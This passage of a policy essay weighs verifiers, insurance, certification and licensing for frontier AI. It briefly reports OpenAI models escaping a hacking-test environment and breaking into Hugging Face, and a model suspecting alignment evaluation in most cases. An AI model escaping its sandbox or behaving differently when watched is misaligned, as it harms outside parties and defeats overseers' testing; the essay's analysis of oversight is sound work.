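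Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that approved a reckless developer would have to pay the claims. It could hire the same experts as an IVO, or hire an IVO itself, but the IVO would then answer to a company that would lose money if the assessment was wrong. Officials would need to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, but they wouldn't need to know which models are safe.

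Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can punish leniency. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers improve their methods while allowing the government to revoke the licence of one whose work is inadequate. Weil answers that officials who could spot bad verification would need much of the expertise that IVOs were supposed to supply. The Gujarat experiment supports Weil here, since the state's auditors often reported falsely even though they too could lose their certification. But a regulator doesn't need to repeat every assessment, and in Gujarat the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings.

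Repeating an AI assessment would be harder. Two chemists who sample the same drain should get similar answers, but two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, and officials can't wait to see which of them was right. Accuracy bonuses are therefore hard to design for AI. Random assignment and a central pool avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to know the correct answer.

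The FRONTIER Act could adopt both without much new administrative structure. The July bill already lets the Commerce Department charge large developers a yearly fee to cover the cost of registering them. The department could charge a larger fee, pool the money, and assign an IVO to each developer. This would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Ball want, though IVOs could still compete for licences and assignments on the quality of their methods.

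The small number of developers is a problem for any version. With five developers and five IVOs, each IVO would have one client on average, and losing it could put the IVO out of business. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only four other verifiers could take over the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another plan that relies on private assessors, suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. That seems right if the government can hire the staff, but supporters of IVOs doubt that it can.

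Weil's alternative has weaknesses too. Developers would still choose their insurers, and British steam users sometimes bought £100 boiler policies that gave the insurer little reason to inspect. A high compulsory minimum for coverage would strengthen the incentive to inspect, because the insurer would have much more to lose. But it wouldn't help with a catastrophe larger than the insurer could pay for. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in such cases, and would add public oversight and make insurers liable for false assessments.

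Weil may also have misread why UL's certification still works now that manufacturers pay for it. Weil says buyers of electrical goods demand rigorous testing because they are usually the people at risk. But buyers can't judge the tests, and much of the demand for UL's mark came from insurers, electrical codes and workplace rules. A law could create the same kind of demand for AI verification, even though many of the people at risk are not customers. But the law couldn't guarantee that the verification was any good. Federal Pacific's defective circuit breakers, for example, carried UL's mark for years.

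The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Ball, Weil and Fathom's Bri Treece are all co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), although the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

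### Access to the evidence at Anthropic

Better rules on selection and payment don't help an inspector who can't see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still depends on them for access, and its work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much that access can vary.

In February, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed both the evidence and the cuts Anthropic made for the public version. METR also reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on AI doing AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated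 R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

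Anthropic's reason is plausible. Details of how a company has accelerated its research would be valuable to its rivals, and people who worry about a race between AI companies have good reason to want those details kept secret. Anthropic's control over access also didn't stop METR from saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the estimate against the best evidence for it. They have to trust METR's judgement, and the company being assessed decided how much of the evidence they could see.

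The FRONTIER Act's July text would improve on this arrangement without making trade secrets public. The verifier would have a legal right to unredacted material, and a government official would receive its report directly. Officials could question the verifier's reasoning even if the public saw only a redacted version. The IAEA similarly reports to its member governments while keeping the details of nuclear plants confidential.

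Even with a right of access, an inspector can't be sure that a company has handed over everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest level. METR itself said that the methods used in an earlier Anthropic review wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. When California's DMV learned what Cruise had left out, it could suspend the company's permits. METR has no such power, and a company that disliked its questions could stop inviting it.

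## Can AI risks be insured?

Weil's plan to have insurers verify AI developers can work only if insurers are willing to cover those developers. Hartford could insure boilers because four conditions held reasonably well. There were many similar boilers, and one explosion rarely caused another. Inspectors could find many of the causes before a boiler exploded. The insurer could afford a typical loss. Most customers wanted to keep their policies, so they had a reason to follow the inspector's advice.

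Some AI risks fit this pattern. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about CAD 812 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A catastrophe, such as a frontier model helping terrorists to start a pandemic, fits the pattern badly.

### How AI differs from boilers

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 through a chatbot's mistake. An insurer that covers them all expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the mistakes are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 claims, so $13 million is enough for nearly any year. But if every firm uses the same model, and a fault in it would hit them all at once, the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs about 77 times as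 much in reserve to cover the worst case.

Real chatbots fall between these cases. Firms write their own instructions and refund rules, but many build on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

AI losses also vary enormously in size. CSIS lists Air Canada's CAD 812, the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement as the same kind of failure, but Arup was the victim of a fraud, and Anthropic's case concerned pirated copies of books. An insurer could price these risks separately, as it does fire and theft, and would face a narrower range of losses for each.

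*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they can't do with a nuclear reactor. A tester could ask an airline's chatbot about refunds thousands of times in an afternoon. But the next software update may make the results obsolete, whereas a boiler inspection stays useful for longer because the plates usually take months or years to corrode. Frontier models are harder for insurers to assess. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access and public tests had become too easy.

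Any insurer can pay a claim of CAD 812, but AI losses can be much larger. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, at most a fifth of the amount in Anthropic's settlement. A catastrophe could cause far greater losses. Trout cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion.

A small company that sells AI software may need insurance to win contracts, and would then have to accept the insurer's conditions. The largest developers have other options. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. OpenAI's standard contract also caps most of its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, which leaves much of the risk with the customer.

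The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI in October 2025. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three parts, had significant problems with five and passed one. The parts it failed included those on the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its clients.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Older business policies usually didn't mention AI, so they may have to pay for AI losses that nobody priced. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if companies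 worry about silent cover.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a claimant's lawyer could endanger the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

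More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests by April 2026. Insurers have so far withdrawn less cover than these figures suggest, because an insurer can get permission to use an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. But some insurers have started using theirs, and *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August 2026. In Britain, some insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

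The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of AI becoming uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a separate market to develop. They may well be right about routine losses.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so this was an external harm. Some cyber policies may not cover such a break-in, depending on whether their definition of a "user" includes an AI agent. ISO had already begun drafting exclusions for agents that month.

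### Insurers that sell AI cover

Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a measure such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re itself evaluated. This is close to Hartford's method, but it suits tasks with a clear right answer better than open-ended conversation.

Armilla sells policies backed by two underwriters at Lloyd's of London, Chaucer and Axis Capital. The policies cover false outputs, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.

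Hartford Steam Boiler, which Munich Re now owns, announced AI liability cover in March 2026. Musselwhite (2026), in *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*, reports that it covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage and advertising, such as a suit over a defamatory blog post written by AI. HSB planned to sell the cover only through other insurers' policies, once regulators approved it, so the company would have less direct contact with customers than its boiler inspectors had.

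The insurer Cowbell launched a policy in November 2026 for small American firms that use AI agents. Among other things, it covers cases in which an agent acts without required approval or exposes private data, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Cowbell sells it on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved the wording and that a state guarantee fund won't pay if the insurer fails.

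Beazley, which insures through Lloyd's, has added cover for companies that voluntarily shut down an AI system (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). This could make AI safer even if Beazley never inspects anything. A company with a misbehaving AI agent may keep it running to avoid losing business, just as the British mill owners were reluctant to stop their boilers for inspection. Insurance that pays for the lost business gives the company less reason to keep the agent running.

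### The AI Underwriting Company

AIUC does for AI agents some of what UL and Hartford did. Outside evaluators check a customer's agent every quarter against AIUC's written standard, AIUC-1. Only certified customers can buy insurance, with cover of up to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a policyholder in February 2026.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer (Fortune, 2025). In Transformer, Kvist, Dattani and Cristian Trout argue that insurance links safeguards to sales, because large customers want their suppliers to be insured and insurers want those suppliers to be careful. They admit that insurers lack good risk models for frontier AI. AIUC is trying to supply those models, so its founders have a commercial interest in the argument.

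Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* objects that data aren't independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. This objection isn't decisive, because Hartford inspected the boilers it insured and lost money if it was wrong. AIUC has the same incentive to be accurate only to the extent that it bears losses itself rather than passing them to other insurers. The article's stronger objection is that its author had seen no public demonstration that AI test scores predict how often customers will make claims or how large the claims will be. Without that link, an insurer can require a certificate as a condition of cover but can't use it to set the premium.

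### Insurance as private regulation

In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators don't generally have better information than insurers and aren't paid for performance. An insurer collects information about its customers as part of its business, and loses money if it misjudges their risk.

Trout adds that insurance can correct incentives that were poor to begin with. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to encourage brick. AI safety research is similar, because one developer pays for it and its competitors can use the results. An insurer that covered most developers could gain from paying for the research itself. Trout also thinks that competition makes developers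 take too many risks and that an insurer, which doesn't compete with them, could restrain them.

Abraham and another law professor, Daniel Schwarcz, argued in 2022 that insurers rarely achieve this much. They think most of insurers' safety work just limits the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year without insurance. Insurance makes firms less careful, which raises the number to 130, and insurers' inspections then lower it to 110. The inspections prevent 20 accidents, but the industry still has ten more than it would without insurance.

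Trout accepts that insurance should be compared with a world without it, and concludes that it is most likely to reduce harm when uninsured firms already take too little care. Frontier developers probably do take too little care, since they couldn't pay for a catastrophe and many of the victims wouldn't be their customers. That leaves room for improvement, but an insurer still has to find out which precautions work and persuade developers to take them.

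Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that can't lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report suggested that insurance alone could make companies pay for the harm they cause. Trout's example is workers' compensation. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and the injury rate halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways during those years, so the insurers' share of the improvement is uncertain.

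### What happened with cyber insurance

The first cyber insurance policies appeared in the late 1990s and had narrow cover and low limits. Insurers then removed digital losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them, as they are now starting to do with AI. CSIS says the market took about twenty years to mature, and that data from large breaches between 2013 and 2017 helped insurers set prices.

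Cyber insurance didn't necessarily improve clients' security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are pessimistic about using insurance to make AI safer. Their study of cyber insurance found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. CSIS largely accepts this criticism and says that cyber insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' security controls.

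Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently begun to improve their clients' security. Insurers once relied on long yearly questionnaires, but some now scan clients' systems continuously, and many require measures such as a second login step. This is progress, but it took more than twenty years, and scans can miss careless behaviour by staff.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers can't judge each client accurately, because a client's size and industry predict total claims well enough. This seems to me to help the sceptics, since an insurer that can make money without knowing which clients are careful has less reason to find out. Trout replies that even crude premiums would slow a reckless industry, because developers would pay more as they deployed more AI. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

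Sometimes insurers find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The client then learned less about how to prevent another breach. Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and making developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence.

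### The Price-Anderson scheme

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk of a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited reactor owners' liability to the public and set up a scheme to pay claims, which now has several layers. The current figures below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The AI column shows a proposal in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, as CSIS describes it.

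| Layer | US nuclear power | Proposed AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private cover | $500 million for each site | About $500 million |
| Industry | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all | A pool in the low tens of billions |
| Surcharge | Up to 5 per cent more per reactor, or about $750 million in all | – |
| Government | Congress decides whether to provide more | Federal support above the industry's money |

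The nuclear layers add up to about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay into the industry layer only after an accident that exhausts the private cover. The charge is the same for every large power reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An accident that caused $5 billion of damage would use up the $500 million of private cover and leave $4.5 billion for the owners to pay, or about $47 million per reactor. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover then available.

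A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of private cover, or 0.22 per cent of the sum insured. Hartford initially charged 1 per cent or more for boilers.

The scheme gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Reddy says in an online essay that this is partly why American operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute opened after Three Mile Island, when the government was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety came from insurance.

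Sharing the cost would be harder for AI developers. If five of them divided the same $4.5 billion, each would owe $900 million, possibly just as the accident was driving away their customers and investors.

An AI accident would also be harder to define than a nuclear one. Reactors are in known locations, but a faulty model might harm thousands of businesses, and several people's decisions might come between the model and the harm. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which failures count and who decides. Otherwise the courts could spend years on the question, as they did after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to Merck's $1.4 billion claim.

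*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones. CSIS would prepare a federal layer but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. Waiting makes sense for ordinary AI losses, but data on a catastrophe that has never happened may come too late or not at all.

### Losses above the limit

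Whoever pays for a disaster has a financial reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount they might have to pay:

Expected payment = probability × the smaller of the damage and the limit

If a catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion a year. An insurer with a $20 billion limit would expect to pay only $200 million a year. A precaution that cut the damage to $100 billion would save nothing for the insurer, which would still pay its full limit. One that halved the probability would prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $100 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $100 million a year on it.

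The result is the same if there is no written limit and $20 billion is all the money the insurer has. Bankruptcy also limits what a developer can lose, so if the insurer and the developer can each pay $20 billion, neither has a financial reason to consider losses above that amount. Nuclear power has this problem too. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, including work at the plant, more than eleven times the total in the American scheme.

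In Noema, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI system caused a harm that its developer could afford to compensate, and the harm was a sign of a much larger danger, a court would add a charge for that danger. The idea is sound in principle, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Some American states also don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so insurers there would have less reason to help prevent the harms that lead to them.

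Trout argues that insurers are good at pricing catastrophes when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at 1 in 400 per reactor each year, while a government study put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure was about right, but that depends on what counts as serious. Since the mid-1970s, American power reactors have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If only meltdowns count, the actual rate is between the two estimates, somewhat closer to the government's. One meltdown is too few to show which estimate was better, and reactors became safer after 1979.

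Trout favors a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together. It would cover catastrophes, set safety requirements and fund research. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and bar them from using captives instead. A mutual would give each developer a reason to object when another took reckless risks, because they would all share the cost. But they would also all want low premiums and loose requirements, and the mutual would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what its members could pay.

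## Certifying and licensing AI systems

A certifier can fail an AI system, and a government can forbid it, even if no one could pay for the disaster it might cause. But both need a way to tell a safe system from a dangerous one, which is harder with AI than with woodstoves.

### What a certificate needs

UL's certificate for a woodstove depends on four things. The stove's design is fixed, so next month's units should match the samples UL tested. UL has a written standard to test the samples against. The tests predict reasonably well how the stove will behave in a house, and factory visits can detect later changes.

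Changes to a general-purpose AI model are easier to detect than changes to a stove. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are stored in a computer file, and a short mathematical fingerprint of the file will show whether even one digit has changed. But a business that uses the model adds its own instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools such as a web browser, and it can change any of them overnight. A model that is harmless when it corrects spelling may be dangerous when it can make payments. A certificate for the weights alone would therefore leave out much of what makes a system safe or dangerous, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the whole system may become misleading within days or weeks.

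A standard is easy to write for a narrow task. An airline can write down its refund policy and check whether its chatbot follows it. People ask a general-purpose model for legal advice, computer code and wedding speeches, so nobody can list everything it should do. A standard for such a model has to focus on a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or on how the company manages risk.

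Testing is the weakest part of certifying AI systems. UL's engineers know the main ways a stove can start a fire, but a model's users keep finding uses that its testers never considered, and some try to make it misbehave.

Changes made after certification are easier to detect in an AI model than in a manufactured product. UL can visit a factory only occasionally, while an outsider with access to a model can send it the same questions every day and compare the answers. The comparison can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous.

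### UL 3115

UL Solutions, UL's for-profit testing arm, certifies products containing AI against a document called UL 3115. *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples such as heating controls, customer-service chatbots and AI safety functions in circuit breakers. The evaluation covers technical matters such as reliability, ethical matters such as bias and privacy, and how the applicant manages the product over its life. The first certificates went to Qcells and Omniconn for autonomous AI systems.

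UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that UL can revise more quickly than a full standard. This is sensible for a new technology, and UL similarly certified woodstoves against an unpublished standard for 25 years. But the evidence behind its AI certifications is thinner than it was for woodstoves. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone says that UL delivers the service "entirely through document review". He also says that "we test how a system responds", but he may mean that UL reviews the customer's own test results, since the company's description of the process mentions reviewing "testing evidence".

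A manufacturer could therefore pass by submitting false documents. Federal Pacific got its circuit breakers past UL even though UL tested samples itself. This weakness matters less for physical products, because UL 3115 supplements the usual product standards. A circuit breaker with AI in it should still face the ordinary electrical tests, but a chatbot may face no second test. Slone cautions that the certificate applies to one version and one use at one time and doesn't imply that the product is free of risk.

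### AIUC-1

AIUC, the company that insures AI agents, also certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard has more than 50 safeguards and requires a new certificate every year, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, lists the six areas the safeguards cover: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

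According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, AIUC-1 requires a company to restrict who can administer the agent, list the kinds of harmful output it might produce, test it before deployment and have controls against high-risk advice and "angry responses". These requirements will matter to most businesses that buy a customer-service agent, but they have little to do with whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

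AIUC-1 involves testing the agent, which is a clear advantage over UL 3115. But the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to submit. The vendor also chooses its audit firm from those AIUC has accredited. Schellman, one of these firms, says an assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and help close them before starting technical testing.

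Helping customers fix defects, as Hartford's inspectors did, may do more good than denying them certification. But staff who advised on a repair may be too ready to believe it worked.

### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors examine the whole company developing a frontier model, including models that only its own staff use, because a model can do damage without going on sale. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels and gives very rough cost estimates.

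| Level | Duration | Examples of what auditors can examine | What could escape them | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, some documents, key staff | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff in several departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
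| 3 | Several years | The inside of every model, all training data, internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus the computer chips and buildings, at short notice | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The largest practical difference is between levels 1 and 2. A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it trained the model and what else it is running. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether customers are getting the audited model and whether staff followed the release procedure. This would catch a company that published only its best results.

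Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse an audit. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI, a $1 million audit would add 0.01 per cent. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow during 2027 if serious investment began soon. The group includes employees of AIUC and UL Solutions, which could both gain from a larger market for audits.

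The market for external safety audits may be about to grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on the level of audit they buy.

### How much testing can prove

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the safety of critical computer systems, doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence in AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they argue that the methods people use for everyday software don't scale up to critical systems, where the necessary confidence is orders of magnitude higher. A standard piece of statistics illustrates the problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less often than some acceptable rate, a tester needs roughly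 this many tests without a single failure:

Tests needed = 3 ÷ acceptable failure rate

If an airline can accept one wrong answer in 1,000, 3,000 tests without an error are enough, and a computer can run them in an afternoon. Aircraft designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers instead keep flight controls simple enough to analyse, so much of their confidence comes from understanding why the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think we lack theories that would give us a similar understanding of AI.

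The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. This assumption fails for an attacker who tries thousands of wordings until one gets past the safeguards. Unlike a stove, an AI system may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

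Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They say that even rigorous tests of a model in isolation are insufficient, and that auditors should also examine the developer's safety case, look inside the model for signs that it is hiding an ability, interview staff, and keep monitoring the model after release. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which should lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour structured safety arguments, so the two papers broadly agree on method.

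Still, the auditors' answer is only partial. The higher levels mostly add confidence in the company. Auditors can establish that it didn't hide a training run or quietly remove a safeguard, but an honest company can build a model that nobody understands. The auditors acknowledge that even at level 3, the best alignment techniques could have unknown weaknesses. No known test would have revealed the crack in the Brockton boiler either. But boilermakers could at least switch to a better joint, while frontier developers have no equally well-understood design to switch to.

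Certifiers can truthfully state that competent people looked hard for problems in an AI system and found none, but this doesn't prove that there are none. That limit hardly matters for a refund chatbot, but for a model that might help to start a pandemic, the government has to decide whether such a search is enough.

### Four things to license

A government could license the developer, the model, the use or the individual agent, and people who call for "licensing AI" often don't say which. For an AI system that prescribes medicine, a developer's licence would mean officials considered the company competent to build powerful models. A licence for the model might depend on whether it gives dangerous help to criminals. A licence for the use would cover prescribing and depend on whether patients get the right drug. A licence for the individual agent would cover one running copy, and the government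 could withdraw it if that copy misbehaved.

None of these replaces the others. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be bad at recognising skin disease, and a good prescribing system may run on a model that is dangerous in other hands. Licensing each copy seems impractical because a company can start thousands in minutes, and they will share most of the same faults. Registration makes more sense for individual agents.

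When approval is required also matters. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a licence required only before public release would have come too late.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require licenses for models. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that IVOs would evaluate the models.

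The US government already has some of this power in practice. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and the company agreed. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress considers this de facto government approval of releases. A statute could at least set out the criteria and give developers a way to appeal, which an informal request doesn't.

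The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

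Neither bill was law at the start of December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Schiff would have to introduce his again.

In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was "one of the most promising suggestions". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a good precedent. It stations resident inspectors at power plants and moves them after several years, because inspectors who work beside the same people for too long may lose their objectivity. A resident inspector at Cruise might have got the full video of its accident to California's DMV sooner.

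### Delay, cost and expertise

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

One important weakness of an emergency order, compared with a licence, is that the burden of proof can fall on the government. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provided for emergency orders, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the government has to justify an order if the developer challenges it. An applicant for a licence, by contrast, normally has to show that it meets the conditions. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for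 frontier models, the side with the burden of proof will tend to lose.

Licensing can also delay useful products. Lawmakers could set a deadline for officials to decide and let the developer go ahead if they miss it, as an earlier federal framework did. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, a staff shortage would hold back every model, including the safe ones. Under either rule, the agency would have to hire enough people to meet its deadlines.

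The cost of approval would burden small firms more. A $1 million audit is trivial for OpenAI but would take 5 per cent of a start-up's $20 million budget. Established firms may welcome this, as the railways welcomed the Red Flag laws. A spending threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would exempt most small firms. But developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same capability, so a threshold set in dollars will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless officials keep lowering it.

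The hardest objection to answer is that officials don't know how to tell which models are safe. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". It argues instead for licensed private verifiers, who could attract money and talent to develop the tests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies told the Senate in September that government must set the standards, because AI companies can't be trusted to write their own rules.

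These positions are compatible. The 1852 steamboat inspectors had no theory for predicting every explosion, but a pressure test with a fixed limit probably still saved lives. Officials could set a few requirements that don't depend on resolving the open scientific questions, such as secure test environments and unredacted access for evaluators, while private bodies work on better tests. No one can yet certify that a frontier model is safe in general. Licensing one means accepting a risk of unknown size, and it would be better if officials stated this in the licence.

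### Outside assessors in the EU

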